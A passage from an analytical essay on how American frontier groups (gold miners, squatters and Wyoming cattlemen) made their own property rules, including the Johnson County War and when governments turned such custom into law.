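Kimbrough tested this reasoning with a computer simulation in which agents moved around a grid in search of a resource. Each agent had fixed dispositions about whether to invade claims, defend its own and defend other agents' claims, and the more successful dispositions spread. Claims were less secure when yields were uneven, and much less secure when the resource was also scarce. Agents rarely defended each other under any conditions, which fits poorly with Umbeck's view that miners would help any holder who had followed the rules. A simulation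 can't establish what happened in California, but this one produced insecure claims without assuming anything about American culture.

McDowell suggests that miners voted for rules that exposed them to jumpers because a man at a meeting did not know whether he would next be holding a claim or looking for one to jump. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their own place in it, and the miners were actually in something like that position. Clay and Wright accept the point but attribute it to the race for good claims. The uncertainty must have been greater for a man with a shovel in 1850 than for a company that had just paid for a ditch and knew which side it would be on.

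Districts, and later the courts, had to decide what counted as work and which excuses for idleness to accept. Clay and Wright argue that this produced chronic insecurity and litigation. They quote the mining historian Clark Spence, who thought that no other industry in any country had seen legal activity as extensive or as complicated as mining in the American West had. McDowell, however, finds that neighbours on small surface claims mostly settled boundary disputes themselves, and attributes the heavy litigation to companies that diverted whole rivers to reach the gold underneath and got in each other's way.

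Sources disagree about how much violence there was before the codes. Kanazawa writes that confrontations ended in bloodshed fairly regularly before miners organized, whereas Governor Mason, who toured the diggings in July 1848, reported very little crime. Umbeck agrees with Clay and Wright that the codes kept violence down. A miner who kept working his claim could expect other Americans to leave him alone, but he could easily lose it if he went away.

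### Gold rushes in places with a government

McDowell compared California's gold rush with more recent ones and found similar mining rules in countries that had governments and mining laws, so California's rules may not have depended on how little government it had in 1849.

The closest match to California's mining districts is the Brazilian Amazon, where the anthropologist David Cleary spent two years among miners in the 1980s. A man working without machinery held a claim about five metres square. He could lose it if he left it idle, but he seldom had to fight for it. Brazilian law entitled landowners to 10 per cent of what miners found on their land, but owners usually settled for 5 per cent to attract more miners. An owner who tried to reserve ground without working it might find strangers digging there. At Serra Pelada, an extraordinarily rich site, government geologists handed out one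 claim per person by lot. Miners liked the system but evaded it by selling their claims while keeping 1 per cent and leaving their names on the title.

In Benin, the government tried to expel miners after a gold find in 1993. The miners bribed the gendarmes, and many came back as soon as the guards left. The miners also ignored the licences that officials introduced in 1999. Under their own rule, a shaft belonged to the man who discovered it for as long as he kept mining there. Indonesia used soldiers and police to clear illegal miners from private land in 1988, then kept them out with night raids and a permanent police post. Years later the miners had returned, and in January 2001 the company Aurora Gold gave up and left the country with a loss of $42 million.

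McDowell concludes that geology produces these rules. Where gold lies near the surface and can be reached with cheap tools, too many people arrive for anyone to keep them all out, and miners end up with small claims that they hold only as long as they work them. A government could also choose such a system, as the British colonies in Australia and Canada did when they copied California's.

The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that California's rules arose because there was no mining law, but much weaker evidence that state power didn't matter. Brazil, Benin and Indonesia had laws, but for much of the time their governments could not or would not guard the diggings. When Indonesian police were present, they did keep miners out. Ancient Egypt, where gold mining was a royal monopoly, had a very different system. McDowell also acknowledges that scholars have studied very few of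 the past century's hundreds of gold rushes, and that anthropologists have not focused on property rights.

Unlike these other miners, the Californians held formal meetings and passed codes. Miners in Brazil followed much the same rules without writing them down. The Californians may have written theirs because they had no government, although they also came from a country where people were used to calling a meeting, electing a chairman and taking a vote.

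## Why did the cattlemen's customary range rights break down?

A cattleman couldn't hold his range by staying on it and working it, as a California miner could hold his claim, because his herd grazed whole valleys alongside other men's cattle and some of the animals strayed a hundred miles. He needed his neighbours to recognize his range, and an association that could make business difficult for anyone who didn't. This arrangement was strongest in Wyoming around 1884, but by 1892 some of its richest cattlemen had hired gunmen to recover what they had lost.

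### How a cattleman claimed a range

On 12 April 1884, Charles S. Johnston placed a notice in the Glendive Times, a Montana newspaper, to "notify the public" that he claimed a valley off Glendive Creek as a stock range. He described where the valley lay and gave no other grounds for his claim. Terry Anderson's 2005 Colorado College essay, *From the Old West to the New West and Back Again*, quotes the notice as a typical way of establishing grazing rights.

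A cattleman who claimed a range had usually occupied it first, and he might also own a little land beside the nearest stream. A federal report of 1885 found that cattle could not usefully graze more than six or eight miles from water. In theory, a man who owned 320 acres along one mile of stream could therefore control the grass for six miles on either side, or about 7,680 acres. In practice, other people's cattle could walk around the ends of his land to drink. *Wyoming Will Be Your New Home*, Michael Cassity's history of Wyoming agriculture for the Wyoming State Historic Preservation Office, cites a local study of Bates Hole, a dry basin in the middle of the state, where ranchers rarely tried to control range by owning land along a stream. The only likely exception was a company that held nearly five miles of one creek.

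Cattlemen could not buy the whole range. Randy McFerrin and Douglas Wills calculate in *High Noon On the Western Range* (2007) that a cattleman who used every available federal land law could acquire 1,120 acres. A cow needed 20 to 40 acres, so that was enough for 28 to 56 cows.

Even so, people paid for range rights. McFerrin and Wills cite one set in Wyoming that sold for "something over $200,000" and a company that valued its own range rights at $85,000. The cattleman Fred Hesse accepted the use of 50,000 acres from the English rancher Moreton Frewen as payment for debts. Buyers probably would not have paid so much unless they expected others to stay off the range.

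The prices are good evidence that neighbours respected some ranges, but they come from a boom in which investors were careless. Buyers often accepted the seller's ledger as a count of his herd without looking at the animals. An agent who bought cattle for a Scottish-owned company in 1883 said he would consider the purchase very fortunate if the true number was within two or three thousand of the ledger. Such buyers may also have overpaid for grazing.

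Cassity, in *Roundups on Wyoming's Open Range*, describes the customary range as usually vague, unfenced and unenforceable. Headlee, in *Range Wars in Idaho*, reports that in 1888 the supreme court of neighbouring Idaho Territory refused to keep a sheep owner off a cattleman's pasture because the cattleman had shown no prior possession or claim to title. Idaho cattlemen drew "deadlines", boundaries they forbade sheepherders to cross, and enforced them with rifles.

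In 1883, stock growers on the Musselshell range in Montana gave notice that their range was already overstocked and that they would not let newcomers use their corrals or join their roundups. They had no legal power to order anyone off the grass and did not try, but they could refuse to help a newcomer get his cattle back. The notice suggests how a right could be valuable yet unenforceable in court. *How the Western Cattlemen Created Property Rights* (2005), an article from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, treats the notice as a model of private order.

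### Control of the roundup

The Wyoming Stock Growers Association ran the territory's joint roundups. The roundups began with two districts in 1874 and had 31 by 1884, covering nearly all of Wyoming. In spring the cowboys gathered the cattle and branded each calf with its mother's mark, and in the fall they separated the grown steers for market. A roundup on Crazy Woman Creek in 1883 brought together 400 men and 1,400 horses. The association named a foreman for each district to settle disputes and decide when an owner could take his animals away. Few ranchers could have afforded to search so much country alone, so anyone the association shut out was in serious trouble.

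The association could shut people out in several ways. A new member needed a sponsor and the approval of a committee, which rejected men it considered of "bad character". The association also controlled the registration of brands and printed the books that cowboys carried to identify cattle. Wyoming ranchers used several thousand brands, but the first book, printed in 1882, listed only 156, mostly those of the largest ranches. Inspectors checked brands at distant markets, while detectives looked for thieves on the range. The association had a total of three inspectors and detectives in 1880 and 22 in 1885, when it spent $946,916 (in 2005 dollars) on their work.

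The association also kept a blacklist of cowboys whom its members agreed not to hire. A cowboy could be blacklisted just for owning cattle, because the large ranchers assumed he had stolen them from their herds. Oscar Flagg, who worked in northern Wyoming, recalled that nobody would employ him after he bought some cattle and took up government land. Some cowboys did steal cattle, but the blacklist punished any cowboy who tried to become a rancher.

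The association was also well represented in the legislature. In 1882, 55 per cent of the territory's legislators were stockmen and at least a third were members. Every chairman of the legislative committee on livestock between 1875 and 1890 was a member. Under the association's influence, Wyoming reversed the old common-law rule that an owner must fence his animals in. A farmer now had to fence them out, and could claim damages for trampled crops only if the cattle had broken through a lawful fence. The historian W. Turrentine Jackson, whom Cassity quotes, concluded that people generally regarded the association as the "de facto territorial government".

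### The Maverick Law

A maverick was an animal without a brand, usually a calf that had lost its mother. Whoever branded it first became its owner, so every rancher had a reason to brand mavericks before his neighbours did. Cattlemen had once dealt with this by sharing out mavericks under informal rules, for example in proportion to the size of each herd. McFerrin and Wills write that those agreements began to break down as the range filled up.

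In 1884 the Wyoming Stock Growers Association secured the Maverick Law, which replaced the customary rights. The law banned branding before the official spring roundup and gave the association all the mavericks found during the roundup. The association's foremen branded and auctioned them, and the proceeds paid for most of the inspectors and detectives. The University of Utah's *Wyoming Stock Growers Association foreman's record*, a foreman's book from that year, contains descriptions of the cattle he found, instructions from the association and blank bills of sale.

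Sources disagree about who could bid. According to Wyoming History Day's *Maverick Bill*, the law restricted sales to members, but Cassity writes that it required a sale to the highest bidder. The difference may not have mattered much in practice. Lee Moore, a foreman, recalled that when he started to sell yearlings to two ranchers outside the association, its secretary, Thomas Sturgis, wrote back at once that the law was not meant to supply "little thieves" like them.

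The association also confiscated and auctioned non-members' cattle that it found in roundups. An owner could ask for the proceeds, but the association decided what counted as proof of ownership.

The Musselshell ranchers had only refused to work with newcomers, and FEE can reasonably call that exclusion "noncoercive". The Wyoming association could now legally take a man's property even if he had never agreed to its rules. This made it stronger for a few years, but also made it depend on legislators to keep the law and juries to convict under it. After a jury in 1886 acquitted Jack Cooper of stealing a maverick, most people in Johnson County, in the north of the territory, thought the law was unenforceable and perhaps unconstitutional.

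### Too many cattle and not enough members

Cattlemen's associations tried, among other things, to prevent overcrowding, but the Wyoming association failed to do so. In the autumn of 1884 Sturgis told the New York Times that owners had driven 125,000 cattle that season onto the range between the North Platte and Powder rivers. He blamed companies taking advantage of free land, and warned that a stormy winter might kill 20 to 30 per cent of the animals there.

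Some of the offenders were close to the association's leadership. Alexander Swan, a former president, managed the largest ranch in Wyoming for its Scottish owners. In 1884 and 1885 the ranch bought about 11,500 Texas steers for a range that John Clay, a later manager, described as already seriously overstocked. Most died before reaching a market. A range right covered a place rather than a number of cattle, so a member with a recognized range could add animals and leave his neighbours to share the damage. The association had strong measures against newcomers, but there is little sign that it could make a big company keep its herds small.

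The summer of 1886 was exceptionally dry. In November rain fell on the snow and froze, sealing the grass under ice, and the cold lasted until the end of February. Some ranchers lost 80 or 90 per cent of their cattle, but the historian T. A. Larson later estimated the loss across the territory at not much more than 15 per cent, and the assessor in Johnson County reduced his count by only 10 per cent. Both figures are uncertain because nobody knew how many cattle there had been before the winter. Moore, the foreman, took over two herds in the spring of 1887 and needed about seven months to discover that their owners had no cattle left. The Swan brothers went bankrupt that May.

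Cattle prices also kept falling, and by 1891 they were 29 per cent below their 1884 peak, according to McFerrin and Wills. They report that the association's membership fell from 349 to 183 in 1889, while Cassity puts the peak at about 400 and dates the low figure to 1887 or 1888. On either account, the association lost roughly half its members and their fees. It closed its detective bureau in 1888.

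The big ranches also laid off many of their cowboys, and because of the blacklist, those who owned cattle had little hope of being rehired. Many of these men filed claims on public land and started small ranches. The census counted 457 farms and ranches in Wyoming in 1880 and 3,125 in 1890. So as the association weakened, more people had reason to resent it, partly because of its own rules.

Barbed wire helped the newcomers stay. In real terms, 100 pounds cost $308 in 1874, $86 in 1885 and $40 in 1897. Wood and stone were scarce on the plains, and under Wyoming's rule a farmer without a fence bore the loss if a herd damaged his crops. With cheap wire he could protect them and also close off a stream that thousands of cattle had been using.

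The large ranchers bought wire too. One firm used 100 miles of it to close two sides of a 24,000-acre pasture, and a mountain closed off the rest. Government investigators found 130 miles of illegal fence on the Swan ranch in 1886, a year after Congress strengthened the law against enclosing public land. These fences kept out other people's cattle and protected expensive breeding bulls. They probably also weakened the old system from within, since a rancher with a fence needed his neighbours' respect and the joint roundup less. But the price of wire had already fallen 72 per cent by 1885, so cheap wire explains the long decline of the open range better than it explains a war in 1892.

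The association's legal support was disappearing at the same time. Johnson County courts heard nine cases of cattle theft in 1885 and convicted in five. In 1889 they heard 14 and convicted in none, and no theft cases appear in the records after that. The cattlemen said rustlers controlled the juries. Davis examined newspapers and court documents for *The Johnson County War* and found that the cases were deeply flawed and that large rewards had encouraged weak accusations. If he is right, the juries were doing their job, and the figures are weaker evidence of theft in the county than the cattlemen claimed.

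In 1891 the legislature repealed the Maverick Law. It had already transferred control of the roundup to a livestock commission created by a law of 1888. McFerrin and Wills count this transfer as another defeat for the association, which is doubtful because Jackson considered the 1888 law the association's greatest achievement of the session, and the commission was soon seizing cattle that suspected rustlers tried to sell.

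### The invasion of Johnson County

In November 1891 small ranchers in Johnson County formed their own association at Buffalo, the county seat. They announced a roundup for the following spring, a month before the official one, which would give them the first chance at any unbranded calves. McFerrin and Wills identify this as the event that led the big cattlemen to raise a private army.

Davis gives the cattlemen a more personal motive for the invasion. On 1 November 1891 a squad of the association's employees burst into the cabin of Nate Champion, who ran about 200 cattle on public land and insisted that his herd had as much right to the grass as anyone else's. The men fired at him from a few feet away and missed. He shot two of them, one fatally, and recognized a third as they fled. About a month later, gunmen murdered two local ranchers, at least one of whom had heard a member of the squad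 name the others. In February 1892 Champion testified against Joe Elliott, a detective for the association, and the court ordered Elliott to stand trial for attempted murder. Davis thinks that Elliott, if convicted, would probably have named his employers to avoid a long sentence. The cattlemen decided on the invasion early in March.

Both motives probably played a part. The early roundup threatened the association's remaining authority, but fear of the trial better explains why the invaders detoured to kill the main witness.

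On 5 April, 52 men left Cheyenne on a secret train, among them leading cattlemen, their senior employees and 23 hired gunmen. Frank Canton, a former sheriff of Johnson County, carried a list of 70 men the group meant to shoot or hang. They also planned to take over the courthouse and, through it, the county's legal system. On 9 April they surrounded Champion and another man, Nick Ray, at the KC Ranch and killed Ray. Champion held them off for hours, until they set the cabin on fire and shot him as he ran out.

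The delay gave the county time to react. Sheriff Red Angus gathered more than 200 men, and the force eventually grew to over 400. The invaders took shelter at the TA Ranch south of Buffalo, where the posse surrounded them. The posse captured the invaders' supply wagons and used the wheels and axles to build a rolling log fort. They planned to push it up to the ranch house and drive the invaders out with captured dynamite.

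Wyoming's acting governor, Amos Barber, had been the association's surgeon, and according to True West he had tacitly approved the invasion. When he heard about the siege, he telegraphed President Benjamin Harrison for troops. In the text dated 12 April and printed in Field & Stream (2013), Barber reported an "insurrection" against the state government without saying who had invaded whom. The telegrams failed to get through, so Wyoming's two senators went to the White House at night and woke Harrison. Soldiers from Fort McKinney reached the ranch on the morning of 13 April, just as the besiegers were moving their log fort forward, and took the invaders into custody.

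Barber then refused to let anyone question the prisoners. Johnson County had to pay for their food, housing and prosecution. Eight months later the court dismissed all the charges, because it could not seat a jury and the county had run out of money. Voters punished the cattlemen that autumn by replacing their Republican allies with a Democratic governor and congressman. In 1893 the association, still short of money, opened its membership to every stock grower in Wyoming, including the small ranchers it had spent a decade trying to exclude.

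### Why people fought there

Most land in Wyoming passed from public to private ownership without organized violence, so McFerrin and Wills ask why Johnson County was different. They adapt a model that Lee Alston, Gary Libecap and Bernardo Mueller built to study land conflicts in the Brazilian Amazon. The model explains why two sides would fight over a range right that was already failing, but not why the right failed.

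Ranchers choose how much effort, v, to put into keeping the land. Homesteaders, who in this model include small cattle ranchers, choose how much effort, s, to put into occupying it and resisting eviction. L is the value of the land, and C(v) and C(s) are the costs of each side's effort. The chance that the ranchers hold the land by their own efforts is β. If they fail, there is a chance, θ, that the federal government will intervene for the homesteaders. The ranchers try to get the most from

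βL + (1 − β)(1 − θ)L − C(v)

and the homesteaders from

(1 − β)θL − C(s).

The homesteaders therefore win only if the ranchers' efforts fail and the government steps in.

Suppose the land is worth $1,000, β is 60 per cent and θ is 50 per cent. Before costs, the ranchers can expect $800 and the homesteaders $200. Raising β to 70 per cent would gain the ranchers $50, so they would do it if the extra effort cost less than that. If the homesteaders' efforts had pushed θ up to 80 per cent, the same rise in β would be worth $80 to the ranchers, so they fight harder when homesteaders do. The homesteaders, however, ease off when ranchers fight harder, because raising θ by ten points is worth $40 to them when β is 60 per cent but only $30 when β is 70 per cent.

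A single change can therefore increase one side's effort and reduce the other's. Violence becomes likely when both sides' efforts rise together, and McFerrin and Wills argue that changes in six conditions had raised both.

| Condition | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the land (L) | Rose | Crop values rose 38 per cent and freight costs fell 37 per cent from 1884 to 1891, outweighing cheaper cattle |
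| Cost of effort (C) | Fell | Barbed wire became much cheaper |
| Strength of the ranchers' customary rights (p) | Fell | The association lost members and detectives |
| Federal support for homesteaders (g) | Rose | Congress acted against illegal fences, and the land commissioner favoured homesteaders |
| Local government support for ranchers (k) | Fell | Convictions stopped and the legislature repealed the Maverick Law |
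| Ratio of ranchers to homesteaders (n) | Low in the north-east | The two groups were about equal in number, so either might expect to win |

The result depends on an assumption about which side responds more strongly. When local courts stop helping ranchers, for example, homesteaders clearly make more effort. Ranchers have less reason to make an effort because it is less likely to work, but more reason because the homesteaders are trying harder, and the model alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. McFerrin and Wills had no data to settle this, so they assume that homesteaders always respond more strongly, because a homestead was usually everything its owner had, whereas a disputed piece of range was a small part of a rancher's capital. This is plausible, but under a different assumption one side's effort could fall.

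The population ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. No county figures existed, so McFerrin and Wills estimated them from the share of farmland under cereals, using a relationship they found across seven western states. They get 1.09 cattlemen per farmer in Johnson County, but 1.05 in Fremont County, which had no such war. The census category behind the ratio also covered all stock raisers and herders, so it would have included Nate Champion, who belongs with the homesteaders in the model.

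The model also assumes that the federal government might help the homesteaders but never the ranchers. That fits the campaign against illegal fences in the 1880s, but when federal troops intervened in April 1892, they saved the ranchers' army from the county posse.

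## When did governments turn frontier custom into law?

Congress let squatters and gold miners buy the ground they held under their own rules, but it never gave cattlemen the range. Cattlemen waited until 1934, and then got only grazing permits that the government could decline to renew. The reasons for the difference bear on whether lawmakers are likely to adopt AI companies' rules.

### Squatters get their price

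The preemption act of 1830 and the permanent one of 1841 kept the claim clubs' main rules. The first person to occupy and improve a piece of land had the best right to buy it, at the minimum price. But he could buy only 160 acres, half of what the Omaha club allowed, and he had to live on the land. He also had to swear that he had not settled there to sell at a profit, and he could use the right only once. Congress in effect protected settlers who meant to farm, but not the trade in claims at places like Fort Dodge.

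Congress kept lowering the price of land, and in 1854 it cut the price of land that had failed to sell to as little as 12.5 cents an acre. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could have 160 acres in return for living there for five years. Libecap cites an estimate of about 175 million acres bought under the preemption laws, and counts 2,758,818 homestead entries between 1863 and 1920, covering nearly 438 million acres. An entry was only an application, and many settlers left before they earned the title. Even so, occupying and improving land, which Congress had once punished, became an ordinary way to get a farm.

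### Squatting in the hope of a law

Each concession also encouraged settlers to expect another. In 1852 a ranch manager in California reported that settlers were taking up "what they call a preemption of 160 acres", a year before Congress extended preemption to the state. The land probably belonged to somebody else. Spain and Mexico had granted about 750 tracts in California, covering more than 12 million acres of very fertile land. The United States had promised in the 1848 peace treaty to respect such property, but an 1851 act made owners prove their grants before a commission and then, if either side appealed, in the federal courts. The process took 17 years on average. If a grant failed, the land would join the public domain, and the people living on it could buy it at the government's price.

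*Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence* (Clay 2005) describes what happened in the meantime. Squatters settled on at least 71 of the 750 land claims in the study, more often where the claim was large or the land valuable. Owners had to sue to remove them, and could lose. In Santa Cruz County, one owner took members of a squatters' club to court for cutting his hay and building houses on his meadow, and found that every juror belonged to the Squatters' League. In 1861 squatters near San Jose defied a U.S. Supreme Court ruling in the owner's favour. Their cannon frightened off the sheriff's posse, and they marched through the city.

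Farming suffered in counties with land grants. In 1860, they produced about half a standard deviation less per acre than other counties, and the gap shrank over the next thirty years as the courts settled titles. The counties may have differed in other ways, but Clay argues that the grant counties had, if anything, better soil, and their later recovery supports that argument.

Leases could have given both sides some security. Thomas Larkin, who owned several grants, offered his squatters leases at a nominal rent, but most refused. Clay found leases on only 13 of the 71 claims. Some squatters probably thought they would never have to leave, and others were under pressure from their neighbours. One man who accepted Larkin's title told him that doing so had made enemies of all but one of the neighbours. Violence occurred on at least 14 of the claims, and Clay suggests that squatters sometimes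 used it to make owners pay for the houses and fences the squatters would otherwise lose.

Between 1849 and 1858, California's legislature passed three laws that favoured squatters. Federal legislation overruled the first, and the courts struck down the other two. Clay thinks these reversals discouraged further squatting and so limited the violence. That is plausible, although nobody can observe how many more people would have squatted if the laws had survived. Congress had been able to forgive squatters in the Midwest at the Treasury's expense, but forgiving them in California would have meant taking land from owners whose property the United States had promised to protect.

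### Lead, then gold

Congress was lenient with gold miners partly because the government had already failed at leasing lead mines. In 1785 Congress had reserved a third of all gold, silver, lead and copper mines for the government, and from 1824 officials leased lead land in the Galena district of Illinois, Iowa and Wisconsin. Each miner received an exclusive permit to work a certain area and had to take his ore to a licensed smelter, who paid the government a 10 per cent royalty. The design was reasonable, since a few smelters should have been easier to watch than hundreds of miners.

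Clay and Wright, in Cole and Ostrom's volume, report that federal leasing of mineral land worked fairly well in the 1820s, when both output and revenue grew. In the 1830s, many people stopped paying. The government could not control even its own agents, who helped smelters evade the royalty and fraudulently sold valuable mineral land at farmland prices, almost certainly for private payments. The government collected no revenue from the mining boom of 1836 to 1840. It tried leasing again for copper in Michigan, with no more success, and abandoned the system in 1846.

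After 1849 Congress considered licences, leases, auctions and sales of small tracts for the California gold fields. The government had failed to collect money in Illinois and had little chance of doing so three thousand miles away. The new western members of Congress also opposed anything that would drain money from their region. So Congress left the miners alone until 1866. In this case, at least, the government accepted custom largely because it could not enforce anything else.

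California acted sooner, with an 1851 law that required judges to admit miners' customs and rules as evidence in disputes over claims, and to follow them unless they conflicted with state law. The courts also adopted the miners' "first come, first served" rule for water, which gave the best right to whoever first diverted a stream for use. According to *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession*, this rule became the basis of water rights throughout the western United States. Only three of Clay and Wright's 52 early codes mentioned water rights, so the judges must have had much to work out themselves.

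| Law | What it kept | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| California, 1851 | Local customs and rules settled disputes over claims | Judges applied them, and state law took priority |
| Congress, 1866 | Mineral land stayed open to miners, subject to local rules | A miner who had spent $1,000 on a vein claim could buy title at $5 an acre |
| Congress, 1870 | Local rules still applied | Miners could also buy placers, deposits of loose gold in sand and gravel, at $2.50 an acre |
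| Congress, 1872 | A miner who stopped working could lose his claim to someone else | National rules required $100 of work a year and limited each claim to 1,500 by 600 feet on a vein, or 20 acres of placer per person |

The 1872 act required a miner to do $100 of work a year to hold a claim. To get title, the miner had to show $500 of work and then pay for the land. Libecap's summary of the act mistakenly describes the $100 as a condition of getting title.

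The 1872 act also preserved claim jumping. If a holder failed to do his year's work, anyone else could claim the ground as though nobody had ever held it. At Kelsey a miner could lose his claim after five days away, so the act made holders like him much safer, but they could still lose a claim by not working it.

By the time Congress acted, miners on Nevada's Comstock Lode had used up the ore near the surface, and companies with shares on the San Francisco stock exchange were buying small claims and combining them to dig deeper. Congress first offered title to holders of vein claims, the kind these companies were investing in. It did not extend the offer to men working gravel, as most of the forty-niners had, until four years later.

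### What the cattlemen got

The Supreme Court recognised grazing custom in *Buford v. Houtz* (1890), finding "an implied license, growing out of the custom of nearly a hundred years", for people to graze open public land. Everybody had this licence, so it gave no cattleman the right to keep other herds off.

Congress had rejected that exclusive right five years earlier. *Western Grazing* (Donahue, 2005) reports that the 1885 act banned fencing public land, asserting an exclusive right to it without title, and using threats to stop others from crossing it. The act outlawed most of what a cattleman was paying for when he bought a range right, but large ranchers continued to fence public land.

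In 1905 the Wyoming Supreme Court said that under the old custom the first occupant of a range had the better right to it, at least if he stocked it to its fair capacity. The court called this a moral obligation and admitted that the custom had not kept other herds out. The stocking condition was also unfortunate, because a man who left grass for a dry year weakened his claim.

The homestead laws did little to help ranchers. Congress passed no general homestead law for stock-raising until 1916, and that law allowed only 640 acres, when many ranches needed thousands. Cattlemen instead had their employees file entries on land with access to water. *History of Public Land Law Development* adds that they sometimes did this reluctantly, because they paid tax on land they owned but not on public land they used. They also did it to protect themselves against bogus settlers who filed on a range hoping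 the rancher would buy them out.

Leasing was an obvious compromise, but stockmen, farmers and western states argued about it for decades. *The Mizpah-Pumpkin Creek Grazing District* (Muhn, 1987) describes an experiment that helped end the deadlock. In 1928 Congress closed some federal land in southeastern Montana to settlement and let an association of local ranchers lease it. With the state and private land around it, the district covered more than 108,000 acres. The ranchers improved the range and grazed it lightly. By 1931 they had come through a drought that forced their neighbours on the open range to move their herds.

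The Taylor Grazing Act of 1934 brought a permit system to much of the remaining public range. Officials gave preference to people in the livestock business who owned land or water. Applicants also had to prove past use of the public range, according to *The Right to Graze Livestock on the Federal Lands* (Falen and Budd-Falen, 1994). Both tests came from range custom. But permit holders now had to pay a fee and keep to a set number of animals. A permit lasted ten years at most, the Secretary of the Interior had discretion over renewing it, and under the act it gave the holder no "right, title, interest, or estate" in the land.

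Falen and Budd-Falen, both lawyers from ranching families, argue that a rancher's preference is property even if his permit is not. They compare the grazing permit to a building permit, which is not property but depends on owning the lot. In 1955 a tax court called the preference "an indefinitely continuing right". But in 1973 the Supreme Court ruled five to four against a rancher named Fuller, who wanted compensation for the value that grazing permits had added to land the government took from him. Falen and Budd-Falen reply that nobody in that case asked whether the preference itself was property. They may be right about the case, but the wording of the act is still hard to reconcile with their argument.

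### Why the cattlemen did worse

All three groups benefited from weak enforcement, so it cannot explain the difference. A weak government was likely to tolerate a custom, but it could do so for decades without giving anyone legal title.

The number of voters is a better explanation. Libecap describes a formidable coalition in Congress of small landholders, would-be landholders, and territorial politicians who wanted more settlers to help their territories gain statehood. The 50,000 acres that Fred Hesse took over from Moreton Frewen could, in theory, have made 312 homesteads. But having many voters was not always enough. The squatters on California's land grants were also numerous, and they persuaded the legislature but lost in the courts.

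The ideal of the small farm also favoured squatters over cattlemen. In 1880 a federal commission called it "a fundamental principle of political economy" that the man who tilled the soil should own it. Miners got their law even though they were not farmers. Their codes, like the homestead laws, limited how much one man could hold and required him to work it. Range rights had no such limit, and this may have mattered more to Congress than whether the claimant farmed.

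Regional lobbying helped miners because at first they only needed Congress to do nothing. Ranchers needed a new law but couldn't agree on one. Some wanted leases, which would spare them property tax, and others wanted the government to sell the land or give it to the states. Owners of ranches and owners of travelling herds also had different interests. Donahue draws on political scientists' finding that organized groups are usually better at blocking legislation than at obtaining it.

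In his work on the range, Libecap has also argued that the General Land Office, which processed claims, benefited from keeping them small. More claims meant more work and more fees, so its officials had little reason to want one rancher to acquire 50,000 acres in one transaction. This may help explain why the office resisted large holdings. But Congress set the size limits, and many voters wanted farms, so the officials' interest was probably a secondary cause.

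Cattlemen were also late. Hardly anyone argued that the government should keep frontier land until the conservation movement grew in the late nineteenth century. *Federal Lands, Opportunity Costs, and the Administrate State* describes how reformers came to regard federal ownership as necessary for the public good, and how some of them later led the agencies that managed the land. The government kept about 473 million acres, or 21 per cent of the continental United States. In *The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier*, Libecap (2007) concludes that rights based on prior use and local conditions worked best, and that a bad initial allocation is hard to repair. The overgrazed range suggests that ranchers needed firmer rights, though not necessarily ownership, since the Montana ranchers did well with a lease.

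### Influence without title

Donahue argues that ranchers soon gained control of the officials who were supposed to regulate them. Permit holders elected local advisory boards, which decided who received permits. Farrington Carpenter, the first director of grazing and himself a Colorado rancher, said that officials followed the boards' advice in 98.3 per cent of cases. In 1947 the boards paid the salaries of some Bureau of Land Management employees, using fees meant for improving the range.

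The grazing fee for a cow and calf was five cents a month from 1936 to 1946. Wesley Calef, who studied grazing in the Rocky Mountain basins, concluded in 1960 that the government was charging a third or a quarter of the forage's minimum value. He also found that officials rarely revoked a permit, even under extreme provocation. Buyers paid extra for a ranch that came with permits, much as they had once paid for range rights. The bureau was in a poor position to resist because it had few staff, and *Opportunity and Challenge* notes that the law provided for grazing only "pending final disposition" of the land.

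By Donahue's count, fewer than 23,000 livestock producers, about 2 per cent of the national total, held federal grazing permits. Voter numbers therefore explain ranchers' failure to get title to the land much better than they explain ranchers' later influence. Donahue thinks ranchers benefited from sympathetic senators, the social standing of old ranching families and the public's affection for cowboys.

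Donahue, who has argued for removing livestock from the driest public land, describes the evidence for ranchers' dominance as partly anecdotal. Paul Culhane, who studied the bureau and the Forest Service in the 1970s, concluded that neither agency had abandoned its proper mission in order to serve the people it regulated. But he also found that where ranchers were numerous or well connected, they could stop officials from reducing grazing to what the land could support.

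## What happened to people the frontier rules left out?

Frontier groups rarely stopped their members from harming outsiders, and they wrote some of their rules to keep outsiders away. Wyoming cattlemen, for example, used such rules to confiscate small stockmen's cattle. Settlers' and miners' rules gave almost no protection to Native nations, foreign miners, or the farmers downstream from California's gold mines. The farmers won in federal court, but only after seven years of lawsuits.

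### Native nations

The Omaha club formed only after the local tribes had signed treaties, but settlers generally did not want to wait for Native title to end. According to Murtazashvili's *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands*, they moved in early, formed clubs to hold the ground, and became so numerous that the government accepted their claims. In 1830, Congress passed both a general preemption act and the Indian Removal Act, under which eastern nations gave up valuable land for poorer land west of the Mississippi.

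Murtazashvili argues that the United States enforced property rights selectively, protecting some groups' property and taking other groups' property, depending largely on what each course would cost. This differs from the view, common among economists, that property protection is a public good, meaning that everyone can rely on courts and land titles once a government has set them up. Squatters were expensive to remove, so they got titles. Native nations could defend their land fairly well against local militias, but after the Civil War the regular army made it cheaper to take land than to bargain for it.

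Murtazashvili gives evidence that Native people had systems of property, though officials assumed they had none. Some eastern nations marked the corners of fields with stones bearing the name of the owning clan. Bison hunters in the West marked their arrows so that the men who made the kills could claim the best cuts.

In 1887 the Dawes Act offered Native people 160-acre farms, the same size as a homestead. But the government held the land in trust, and the holder could not sell it or borrow against it until a federal agent declared him "competent". A squatter who had settled illegally in Iowa could therefore end up with a better title to his land than a Native farmer had to part of his own nation's reservation. Officials divided up reservations with attractive land first, so they could open the "surplus" to white settlers. When Congress stopped the programme in 1934, tribes still held about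 30 million acres in trust and individuals another 17 million. About 22 million acres had passed into full private ownership, most of it held by non-Indians.

Murtazashvili blames these rules for much of the poverty on reservations today. He cites a study of 39 western reservations that found farmland held in trust for individuals was 30 to 40 per cent less productive than fully owned land, and tribal trust land was 80 to 90 per cent less productive. Poorer soil probably explains part of that gap, since officials had reason to move the best land out of Native ownership, and he acknowledges later work that found both poor land and poor institutions were to blame.

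His argument concerns the federal government more than the clubs. The evidence against California's miners is more direct. McDowell's *We the Miners* describes a ruling majority that expelled foreigners from the diggings and allowed its countrymen to massacre local Native people. Suval's (2022) review of the book also emphasizes the violence that the miners' democratic bodies used, especially against racial minorities.

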